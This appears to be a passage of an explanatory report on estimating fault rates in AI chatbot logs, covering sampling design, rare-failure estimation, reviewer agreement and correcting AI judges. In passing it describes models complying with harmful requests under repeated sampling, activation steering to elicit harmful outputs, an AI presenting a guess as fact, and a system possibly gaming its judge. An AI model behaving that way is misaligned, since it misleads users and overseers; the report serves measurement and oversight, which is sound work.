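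Liu and colleagues used the judge's own uncertainty to decide which groups should get extra labels. This lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and raised it for the other six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top-scoring group as almost certainly well supported, so the method cut that group from 25 labels to five. People found that 23% of those answers were not supported.

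The shop could make the same mistake by assuming that the 95,000 conversations its judge didn't flag have no problems. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score groups, proportional sampling and a plain weighted average, and using a more complex method only if old labels from similar data show that it helps. They tested fixed datasets, not live logs, but the advice suits the shop's example well enough, since a proportional split there is only 0.08 points worse than the best one. They also warn that the usual intervals can be too narrow when some groups have very few labels. For one system, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 86% of the time.

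### How steeply to favour risky conversations

Pinterest has run a risk-weighted sample every day for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant ensures that low-scoring items can still be selected, and items without a score get a typical one. For three kinds of violation, this sample contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as one weighted by views alone, for the same number of labels. If the risk score becomes less accurate, the estimate's interval widens, but the estimate stays unbiased because the weights still reflect each item's actual chance of selection.

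Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by raising the risk score to different powers. Increasing the power from 0, which ignores the score, to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and increasing it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At a power of 4, however, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. This happens because faulty items that the score rates as safe rarely enter the sample, but any that do get a very large weight. For the shop, a single faulty conversation with a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection would add 10,000 faults to the estimate, or 10 percentage points. If the shop set a minimum chance of 1 in 200, the same conversation would add 0.2 points.

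A common warning sign is Kish's *effective sample size*, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It falls as the weights become more unequal. For the shop's 1,000 reviews it is about 550, but the estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 1,500. The difference arises because Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it leaves out the benefit of reading more of the conversations that contain most of the faults. Dobi and colleagues monitor the effective sample size alongside the number of violations found.

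### Several turns from one conversation

Reviewers often grade every turn of a conversation, because they have to read it all anyway. Those grades are not independent, because faults cluster within conversations. If a sample contains n turns, with m turns from each conversation and a correlation of ρ between faults in the same conversation, it is worth only this many independent turns:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

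With five turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 1,000 turns give as much information as about 455 independent ones. A standard error that treats all 1,000 as independent would be too small by a third. The correlation can be higher, as in Ren and colleagues' hand-labelled chats, where it was about 0.57 between the two answers in each conversation.

Grading whole conversations can still be efficient. The 1,000 turns come from 200 conversations, but reviewers would have to open 455 to get the same precision by grading one turn from each. At a correlation of 0.3, however, even a very long conversation gives no more information than about three independent turns.

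Turns also cluster by user. The Google logs hold about 36,000 turns but only 6,300 conversations and 372 people, or about 97 turns per person. If faults in turns by the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the 36,000 turns would provide about as much information as 6,200 independent ones. A study with a few heavy users can therefore include many turns and still provide little evidence about everyone else. The simplest safeguard is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole users, or whole conversations if the log has no user ID, rather than single turns.

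Drawing turns at random also selects long conversations more often, because they have more turns to draw. Nam and colleagues found that conversations in which developers sounded unhappy averaged about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones. If a tenth of the shop's chats have ten turns and the rest have four, a random turn comes from a long chat 22% of the time. This needs no correction when estimating a rate per turn, but to estimate a rate per conversation, the shop has to weight each selected conversation by 1 divided by its number of turns.

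### Faults too rare to find

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no case of the AI revealing another customer's address. The estimated rate is zero, and the usual formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero too. Reviewers can instead estimate how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no case in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result often called the *rule of three*.

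If reviewers find no leaked addresses in 1,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 0.3%, so up to 300 of the shop's 100,000 conversations could still contain one. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 conversations and find no leaks. This calculation, known as the rule of three, assumes a random sample of independent units and reviewers who would recognise the fault.

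If the reviewers had found no faults in the 500 unflagged conversations they read, the true rate among all unflagged conversations could still have been 0.6%, or 570 faulty conversations. Some failures are too rare for any realistic sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

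Logs are also limited because they usually hold only one answer to each message, and the model might have answered differently if asked again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

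Angell and colleagues estimate such small chances by *importance sampling*, which extends inverse-probability weighting to a model's answers. They adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, draw answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's. A harmful answer that the altered model is 20 times as likely to write counts as one twentieth of an answer. This method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as drawing from the original model, and 500 were enough to estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

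Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from a model before and after the training that made a failure rare. ALE has three steps:

- Amplify: reverse the change that the training made to the model's word probabilities, and keep going past the original model until the failure becomes common.
- Locate: use unlabelled outputs to find a strength of reversal at which failures are frequent but not yet near their maximum.
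- Estimate: label about 1,000 outputs at that strength, calculate from the failing ones how fast the failure rate changes with strength, and follow that slope back to the real model.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Of the other four, one was about an eighth of the count and another was five times the count. Importance sampling did far worse on some tasks, once giving about 1% of the true figure, because the amplified model hardly ever wrote the failure in the same form as the real model. All the tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

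Failures can also be concentrated in a few inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures came when a certain fraction was 2/7. Kim and colleagues learned which values caused failures and sampled those more often, which reduced the number of model runs they needed by a factor of up to 156. They could weight the results correctly because they had written the templates and knew how likely each version was, which nobody knows for a customer's message.

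All three methods need newly generated outputs, so none works from logs alone. The methods of Angell and of Reichherzer and colleagues also need the model's word probabilities, which a company that rents a closed model may not be able to get. The published results cover chosen prompts rather than a company's traffic, so to estimate a production rate, the company would have to apply the methods to a random sample of logged messages and average the results. OpenAI already replays sampled conversations to forecast how a new model will behave, and Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of this approach could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling.

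### Conversations that never reach the sample

Large providers can rarely choose from all their conversations, although all the designs so far assume they can. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats (which users choose to keep out of their history), employees' chats, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies use the models. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with file attachments.

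Some of these exclusions define the population being measured. A rate for ordinary ChatGPT users, for example, should not include employees or Codex. But excluding opt-outs and chats with attachments can bias the rate, because ordinary users have these chats too. If nobody can review chats with invoices attached, the rate will miss the AI's errors in reading them. People may also opt out or delete a chat because its subject is sensitive, and an AI may do better or worse on sensitive subjects than on others.

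If a share u of conversations is missing, the resulting error is:

bias = u × (fault rate in the conversations that remain − fault rate in the missing ones)

This formula doesn't include the number of reviews, so reviewing more of the logged conversations doesn't correct for the missing ones. Suppose the shop's 100,000 conversations are only 80% of its traffic, and the missing 20% have a fault rate of 6%. The true prevalence is then 3.56%, not 2.95%. With 1,000 reviews, the interval of 2.1% to 3.8% happens to include the true value. With 10,000 reviews, split equally as before, the interval would shrink to about 2.7% to 3.2% and exclude it.

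The gap left by short retention is the easiest to close. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days and reviews the quarter at the end of March, it has nothing left from January or February. It could draw a small sample every day, as Pinterest does, and have the conversations graded before they expire. It would still lose any chat that a customer deleted first, and it could not link a chat to a complaint that arrived after the chat was deleted.

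A better schedule won't fill the gaps left by conversations the shop isn't allowed to read. The shop can usually count these conversations and publish the number by type next to the rate. It can also give more weight to readable chats that resemble the missing ones, for example in language and subject, but this assumes that chats from people who opt out have the same fault rate as similar chats from people who don't. A business customer that won't share its logs might agree to have its own staff grade a random sample and return only the totals.

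Failing that, the shop can calculate a range. If it assumes that the fault rate in the missing 20% is between 0% and 10%, the overall prevalence is between about 2.4% and 4.4%, before allowing for sampling error. With no assumption about the missing conversations, the upper end is 22%.

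## Labelling errors: human reviewers and AI judges

Even a well-drawn sample can give a wrong rate if its labels are wrong. The shop's estimate of 2.95% and its confidence interval both depend on reviewers having labelled all 1,000 conversations correctly. Human reviewers and AI judges both miss faults, flag acceptable replies and interpret the same rule in different ways.

### How people label conversations

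Reviewers work from a written guide that defines each fault and gives examples, including near misses that don't count. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) wrote such a guide for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They started with 53 kinds of message and ended with 28. One kind is a chatbot telling the user that other people admire them, which doesn't include compliments from the chatbot itself. In each of three rounds, the team labelled messages by hand, compared their labels with an AI judge's, and rewrote the definitions that had caused disagreements.

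Reviewers also need training. T-Tech, the company whose operators rejected half of an AI's suggested messages, has a separate AI that answers customers directly. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks that AI's replies. Professional assessors train in the subject and must pass an exam on examples with known answers. They then receive conversations from several systems mixed together, without knowing which system wrote a reply or whether an AI judge flagged it, a practice called *blinding*. A reviewer who could see the judge's verdict might go along with it, as many radiologists did with wrong suggestions, and the judge would look more accurate than it is.

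In a *double review*, two people label each conversation without seeing each other's labels, and a third settles any disagreements, a step called *adjudication*. The shop should keep the original labels as well as the final ones, because only the originals show how often its reviewers disagree. It should also record the cause of each disagreement. If one reviewer overlooked the delivery date, the adjudicator can correct the label. If the two read the 14-day rule differently, the rule's owner has to decide what it means, and reviewers then have to recheck earlier replies that depend on the answer.

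Double review can't catch a mistake that both reviewers make. If neither knows that the 30-day return period changed on 1 March, they will agree that a reply giving 30 days is correct.

### Any reviewer or a majority

When several people label the same item and nobody adjudicates, the analyst needs a rule for combining their votes. The choice can change the rate several times over. In Moore's study, three of seven reviewers checked each of 280 randomly chosen messages, looking for one of the 28 kinds. These counts follow from their published results:

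| A message counts if | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three reviewers flagged it | 47 | 16.8% |
| At least two flagged it | 25 | 8.9% |
| All three flagged it | 13 | 4.6% |

To see why, suppose each of the shop's reviewers catches 70% of real faults and wrongly flags 4% of sound replies, and that they make their mistakes independently. The true prevalence is 5%:

| Rule for three reviewers | Real faults caught | Sound replies flagged | Resulting rate |
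|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer | 97% | 11.5% | 15.8% |
| Majority | 78% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The any-reviewer rule catches nearly every fault but gives triple the true rate, because there are 19 sound replies for every faulty one and any of the three reviewers can wrongly flag a sound reply. The majority rule comes close to the true rate, partly because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so the gap between the rules is usually smaller than in this example.

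A company looking for faults to fix can reasonably count an answer as faulty if even one reviewer flags it, and accept the false alarms. A majority rule is usually safer for publishing a rate. T-Tech used the any-reviewer rule to test its AI judge because it wanted a judge that missed few faults. For its production figures, it requires at least three of five assessors to choose the same category of error, which they do for about 95% of items.

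Neither rule works well for an item that has two defensible labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that reviewers usually have to pick one label even when they think several are reasonable. If the vote was 2–1 on the toaster, which the customer asked to return before the deadline but posted after it, the split would then look like one reviewer's mistake. The shop could let reviewers tick "either reading is possible" and report those cases separately.

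### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two reviewers, or a reviewer and a judge, give the same label. It is misleading when faults are rare, because two people who hardly ever flag anything will agree on nearly every reply. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

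A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

In the shop's earlier test on 1,000 replies, the reviewers found a fault in 5% and the judge flagged 7.8%. If both had flagged replies at random at those rates, they would both have flagged 0.4% of replies (0.05 × 0.078) and both passed 87.6% (0.95 × 0.922), so chance agreement is 88.0%. They agreed on 95.2%, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.880) ÷ (1 − 0.880), or 0.60.

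Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. Here is the same judge, with 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity, at three levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 95.2% | 88.0% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 0.27 |

As the fault becomes rarer, agreement rises and kappa falls, even though the judge hasn't changed. At 1% prevalence, a judge that never flagged anything would have a kappa of 0 but agree with the reviewers 99% of the time, more often than the real judge does. A low kappa for a rare fault therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad, and kappas from two sets of conversations with different fault rates aren't directly comparable.

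High raw agreement can make an AI judge look more reliable than it is. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 AI judges and found that, on a set of chatbot comparisons called MT-Bench, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement (on a scale where perfect agreement is 100). Gao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* that ByteDance's hallucination judge matched human labels on 82.6% of items. If fewer than 17.4% of those items contained a hallucination, a judge that flagged nothing would have matched more of the labels. The reported accuracy alone doesn't show whether that was so.

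In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed 24 papers on AI judges and drew up a checklist for reporting a judge's accuracy. Their most useful recommendation is to publish the full table of counts, or at least precision and recall, because kappa stays the same if the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped. The shop's judge had 10 misses and 38 false alarms, so its estimate of the rate was too high. With those counts swapped, kappa would still be 0.60, but the estimate would be too low.

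They also show that papers often report the same number under several names. For yes-or-no labels, five common measures (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient) always give the same value, so reporting three of them provides no more evidence than reporting one. Kappa adds information because it falls below that shared value when the judge flags more or fewer items than people do.

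"Cannot tell" labels also need a stated rule. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which a person and a judge each label 100 items "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". Dropping every item that either of them labelled "cannot assess" leaves 70 items, with 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" gives 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.39, and treating it as a third label gives 60% and 0.37. Dropping items also limits the result to those that both the person and the judge labelled "met" or "not met", which are probably the easier ones.

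Combining several rules into one kappa can hide a judge's poor performance on some of them. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a greeting rule that applies to most replies and 0.2 on a refund rule that rarely applies. The average is 0.55, but pooling all the labels before calculating kappa gives well over 0.8. The shop might then trust the judge to spot unapproved refunds, which it does poorly.

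No single kappa threshold shows that a judge is good enough. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead compares judges with people. The average kappa between people was about 0.80, and a judge counted as human-like if its kappa was within one standard deviation of that average. This is a sensible test for subjective faults, on which even careful reviewers disagree. But it assumes that the people are mostly right. Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist makes the same assumption, which they acknowledge is doubtful for open-ended tasks.

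Anyone who tunes a judge's instructions should test the judge on labels not used in the tuning. T-Tech has a second AI judge that checks whether a reply addresses what the customer wanted. Rewriting its instructions raised kappa from 0.37 to 0.65 on the 276 answers used for the rewriting, and from 0.37 to 0.60 on 270 new ones, so testing only on the first set would have slightly overstated the improvement.

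### What the labeller sees

Two careful reviewers can label the same reply differently because they have different information. A reviewer who sees only the help page and order record that the AI retrieved can check whether they support the reply. Another who opens the shop's live systems can check whether the reply was true, provided the records haven't changed since it was sent. They would disagree about a reply that accurately repeated an outdated help page.

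Some models also write out reasoning before they answer, which the customer doesn't see. Suppose the order lookup fails, and the AI writes in its reasoning that it will assume delivery on 12 February, then states that date as fact. If the date happens to be right, a reviewer with only the order record would pass the claim, while one who reads the reasoning would see that it was a guess. To measure deception, as OpenAI does, reviewers need to read the reasoning. They don't need it to measure the rate of false statements, and a persuasive justification could lead them to accept a wrong answer.

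Labels can also depend on how much of the chat is shown. Moore's human reviewers and AI judge both saw the message being labelled and the three before it. This makes the comparison fair, but both could be misled if, for example, the user had said ten messages earlier that the chat was a story. The researchers had particular trouble getting the judge to separate roleplay from sincere statements. They also left out hidden system and tool messages, which can influence what a chatbot writes.

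Human operators can know much that isn't in the AI's sources. Stoianov and colleagues used another AI to check the 8,680 factual claims in 2,760 human-written replies from T-Tech's logs against the sources available to the support AI. Only 74.8% of the claims had full support, and 45.2% of the replies contained at least one claim or question that the checker couldn't resolve. A judge restricted to those sources would therefore give the operators a very high hallucination rate, even though manual review suggested that they had made errors in at most about 5% of the cases inspected.

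About half of the unresolved claims depended on customer records that were incomplete or missing from the AI's tools. Most of the rest involved gaps in its help documents or unwritten rules about service, such as whether support staff could reconsider a decision. T-Tech used these results to fill in the documents and extend the tools. When the developer reviewed 100 examples, about a third of the checker's flags were false alarms, so the true share of unsupported claims was probably below a quarter.

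### One support AI, many error rates

The support AI in that study answers questions about T-Tech's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. It can look up the programme's rules and a customer's applications, but can't change anything. It replaced a scripted bot, and in an eight-day trial it raised the share of conversations closed without an operator from 63.3% to 80.8%.

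Stoianov and colleagues report several error rates for this one system:

| Rate | What counts as an error | Who decided | What they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | An unsupported or distorted claim, or a broken rule | AI judge | Text answers to 500 past conversations |
| 0.6% | A factual claim without support in the AI's evidence | Assessors | Answers in 800 conversations from an earlier nine-day trial |
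| 9.3% | Any consultation error | Assessors | Interactions from the eight-day trial |
| 0.7% | A critical consultation error | Assessors | 722 segments of conversations from the eight-day trial |
| 12.07% | Any consultation error | Assessors | 13,615 consultations after launch |

The 8.6% comes from replaying 500 conversations that the scripted bot had failed to complete and an operator had finished. The researchers cut each one at the customer's last message and had the new AI respond. Its tools returned the customer's records as they stood at the time of the original chat. The 8.6% covers only the 88.9% of cases in which the AI gave a text answer. In the rest, it asked a question, passed the customer to an operator or left the topic. These conversations are harder than ordinary traffic because the scripted bot had already dealt with the easier ones.

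The judge's definition is also broad. It flagged 8.0% of answers for distorting the evidence and 6.3% for breaking a rule, and many answers got both flags. Only 0.8% contained a claim from outside the AI's evidence. In one distortion, the source gives 96 hours for a *status update*, but the AI promises the *bonus* within 96 hours. One rule forbids telling an invited friend how much the inviter will earn.

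This helps explain why assessors found unsupported claims in only 0.6% of production answers. That figure is close to the judge's 0.8% for outside claims, which suggests the assessors mainly counted facts with no source at all. The production conversations were also easier on average.

The 9.3% and the judge's 8.6% measure largely different things, despite being close. Most consultation errors in the trial were failures to deal with what the customer needed, not false statements. Assessors found irrelevant advice in 6.6% of interactions, irrelevant questions in 3.2%, irrelevant actions in 1.5%, and a failure to respond to a customer's frustration in 0.7%. The old bot's total was 25.9%, mostly because it took irrelevant actions.

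Critical errors are the small share of consultation errors that count as most serious under the assessors' written criteria. The AI's critical error rate was 0.7% (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%), well below the company's limit of 5%. The rate in the nine-day trial was similar, at 0.9%.

After launch, assessors recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.07%. This is higher than the trial's 9.3%, but the AI may not have got worse. The 9.3% comes from a comparison of 747 interactions split between the AI and the old bot. If about half were the AI's, the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 12%, so chance could explain most of the difference. The mix of customers or the choice of conversations for review may also have changed. The 12.07% includes minor errors, so it doesn't conflict with the 0.7%.

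T-Tech could truthfully report an error rate of 0.6% or 12%, depending on what it counts as an error. The 0.6% rate is for made-up facts, which might matter to a customer, and the 12% rate is for badly handled conversations, which might matter to a manager.

### Changing the judge

The 8.6% also depends on which model did the judging. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then gave the same instructions and answers to three other models. They did this for two candidate systems, both trained from the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B. One had learned to imitate GPT-5.5's handling of support chats. The other, which T-Tech deployed, had learned from rewards for well-supported answers that covered the verified facts in operators' replies. The last column is a calculation:

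| Judge | Imitation-trained | Reward-trained (deployed) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 8.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.2% | 1.7% | 67% |

All four judges ranked the deployed system first, and the difference was statistically significant for each. But the hallucination rates they measured varied widely. A company that switched its judge from GPT-5.5 to Kimi K3 could report that hallucinations had fallen by more than 80% without changing its support AI. The measured improvement also varied, from about a third with the two OpenAI models to two thirds with the others.

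T-Tech had particular reason to try other judges because GPT-5.5 had also scored the deployed system's answers during training. The system might have learned to get higher scores from GPT-5.5 without becoming more accurate. If that explained the whole advantage, the advantage should have shrunk under judges from other developers, but it grew in relative terms. The comparison doesn't show which of the four rates is closest to the truth, because the researchers tested only the GPT-5.5 judge against human labels.

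Two systems are also fairly easy to rank consistently when one has a much lower error rate than the other. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, had three judges score the same 200 outputs on each of several measures. On some measures the judges disagreed about which outputs were better, not just about how strictly to score them. The lowest agreement score was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Judges can disagree about single answers and still rank two systems the same way, because many individual errors average out over hundreds of answers, but they may rank them differently when the systems are nearly equal.

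### Auditing the disagreements

T-Tech tested the GPT-5.5 judge against human labels on 1,025 answers not used to develop it. Three people reviewed each answer, with up to two more when they disagreed, and an answer counted as faulty if anyone flagged it. The judge had a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.74 and a kappa of only 0.378.

Rare faults can't explain this kappa, because the published figures imply that the reviewers had flagged about 69% of the answers, far above the error rates in production. One likely cause of the disagreement is that the reviewers had live records and asked whether the customer got good advice, while the judge had only the AI's evidence and asked whether the answer followed from it and obeyed the rules.

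Stoianov and colleagues then went through all 291 answers on which the judge and the human labels disagreed:

| Finding | Answers |
|---|---|
| The reviewers flagged a currency symbol that their own software had corrupted | 70 |
| The judge correctly flagged missing information that the reviewers had overlooked | 40 |
| The judge flagged an unsupported but harmless addition | 67 |
| The judge missed a real error | 103 |
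| Other | 11 |

In the 70 currency cases, the AI's original message was fine, but the reviewers' screens showed a corrupted currency symbol. They correctly labelled what they saw. Training or adjudication would not have fixed these errors, because everyone saw the same symbol.

The counts also suggest that the judge raised very few false alarms under its own instructions, which were to flag unsupported additions even if they were harmless. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 107 answers that no reviewer had flagged, which matches the total of the 40 overlooked omissions and the 67 harmless additions. Its main weakness was missing 103 real errors.

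The researchers corrected the 110 labels affected by the currency symbols and the overlooked omissions, which raised kappa from 0.378 to 0.619 without any change to the judge's answers. Calculated precision rose to about 89% and calculated recall to about 83%. Stricter rules for the human labels had a much smaller effect. Before the corrections, requiring three reviewers instead of one to flag an answer raised kappa from 0.378 to 0.434.

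The corrected figure is probably too favourable, because auditing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Nobody audited the roughly 211 answers that neither side had flagged, where both may have missed errors. The researchers who settled the disagreements had also developed the judge. A fairer audit would include a random sample of the agreements and use people who don't know what the judge decided.

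The researchers checked some of the agreements. In 124 answers that both sides had flagged, the judge had reported only broken rules. In 69 of these, the judge had found a real violation, but the reviewers had flagged a corrupted currency symbol. These 69 answers count as agreement in every statistic, although the two sides had found different faults and only the judge's was real. In total, corrupted symbols led reviewers to flag 139 of the 1,025 answers.

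The shop could find a problem like this much earlier by asking reviewers to write a short reason for each flag. Dozens of complaints about strange currency symbols would stand out within a day, whereas yes-or-no labels would show only that the judge and the reviewers disagree.

Close agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge measures something useful either. T-Tech trained another version of its AI to write in the style of its operators, and built a judge to compare how well answers matched the company's templates. The judge agreed reasonably well with people (kappa 0.63) and preferred the operator-style version in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. But with real customers, the operator-style version closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the version T-Tech chose.

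### Testing a judge on random messages

Moore and colleagues faced a larger labelling job, with 391,562 messages from the 19 people's chats. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label all of them and tested it on 560. For each of the 28 kinds of message, they picked ten that the judge had marked as matches and ten at random. The reference label was the majority vote of three reviewers:

| Test messages | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
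|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 560 | 77.9% | 61% | 96% | 0.566 |
| 280 random | 87.1% | 39% | 76% | 0.448 |
| 280 marked by the judge | 68.6% | 66% | 99% | 0.264 |

The researchers chose half the messages because the judge had marked them and the other half at random. The kappa of 0.566 in the study's main text is for both halves combined, and it is higher than the kappa for either half. Reviewers found the fault in 59% of the marked messages but only 9% of the random ones. Combining the halves makes faults much more common than in the logs, and most of the judge's success comes from telling the two groups apart. Choosing messages the judge had already marked also inflates the recall of 96%.

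The random messages are a better guide to the rate for the whole log. Among them, the judge flagged 49 messages, nearly twice the 25 flagged by a majority of the three reviewers but very close to the 47 flagged by at least one. Part of the apparent overcounting may therefore come from requiring a majority. T-Tech compared its judge's flags with those made by at least one reviewer, and the judge flagged somewhat fewer answers.

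The test is too small to show how accurate the judge is for any one kind of message, because there were only 25 faults across 28 kinds. This uncertainty affects the study's best-known figures, such as the estimate that 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The researchers recommend "a healthy uncertainty around claims of proportion" based on AI labels.

Two of the researchers read every message that the AI judge had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, the two most sensitive kinds of message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages about suicide or self-harm (85%) and 82 of the 133 about violence (62%), and the researchers used only the confirmed ones in their results. A full check like this is practical when there are few flagged messages and mistakes are serious, though the judge may still have missed messages in which a user referred to suicide only through euphemisms.

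## Estimating the true rate from an imperfect judge

If a judge raises too many flags to check by hand, an organisation can use a *calibration set* of replies that both human reviewers and the judge have labelled. This set shows how often the judge misses faults and how often it raises false alarms. Analysts can use these error rates to correct the judge's flag rate, or they can start from the reviewers' count and use the judge's flags to make the estimate more precise.

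A "positive" here is a faulty reply. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts correct answers as positive, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. Its results are restated below with faulty replies as positive.

### Correcting the flag rate

A judge flags some faulty replies, which are real catches, and some sound ones, which are false alarms. The expected flag rate is the sum of the two:

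flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in a form that is easier to remember. The estimated true rate is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. The divisor, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound replies as often as faulty ones.

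Suppose the judge flags 5% of the shop's 100,000 replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The estimated prevalence is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 2.6%. At that prevalence, the judge would flag about 2,080 of the 2,600 faulty replies and 2,920 of the 97,400 sound ones, which adds up to the 5,000 it flagged.

An uncorrected judge overcounts faults when the true rate is low and undercounts them when it is high. Lee and colleagues derive the prevalence at which misses and false alarms cancel out, which for this judge is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.20), or 13%. If a company reduced its true rate from 20% to 5%, the flag rate would fall only from 18.4% to 6.9%, understating the improvement.

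### Specificity and rare faults

If the specificity is 95% instead of 97%, the shop's estimate drops from 2.6% to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. The estimate is much less sensitive to errors in the sensitivity:

| | Specificity 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 70% | 0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

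The estimate depends more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity because 974 of every 1,000 replies are sound and only 26 are faulty. A one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.03 points for a one-point error in sensitivity.

The shop has to estimate specificity from a limited number of labels. If reviewers labelled 200 replies as sound and the judge flagged 6 of them, the measured specificity is 97%. The 95% interval for prevalence then extends about 3 points either way, from zero to 5.6%. With four more false alarms among the 200, the prevalence estimate would have been zero. To narrow the interval to 1 point either way, the shop would need about 1,800 replies labelled as sound.

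Many teams build a calibration set with equal numbers of faulty and sound replies, which wastes labels when faults are rare. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives a ratio of about seven sound replies to one faulty reply in the shop's case. With 500 labels, this ratio would reduce the margin from about 2.7 points to 2.0.

Errors by the human reviewers also distort the correction. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the reviewers, who may be wrong. Suppose 2 of the judge's 6 false alarms were real faults that the reviewers had missed. The specificity would then be 98.0% (194 of 198), and the estimated prevalence 3.8% instead of 2.6%. The paper gives a way to correct for this, but it requires knowing the reviewers' error rates and assumes that the reviewers and the judge make mistakes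 independently. Reviewers can avoid most of the problem by rechecking every false alarm, since there are few, but they should also recheck some replies that the judge did not flag.

### When the judge flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 scripted test conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When a judge flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, provided the judge is better than guessing.

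The judge behind the check had detected many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But a conversation failed the check only if the AI crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the software, so the notes did not affect the result. A flag rate of zero from such a check gives no information about how common faults are, which can be estimated only with independent human labels.

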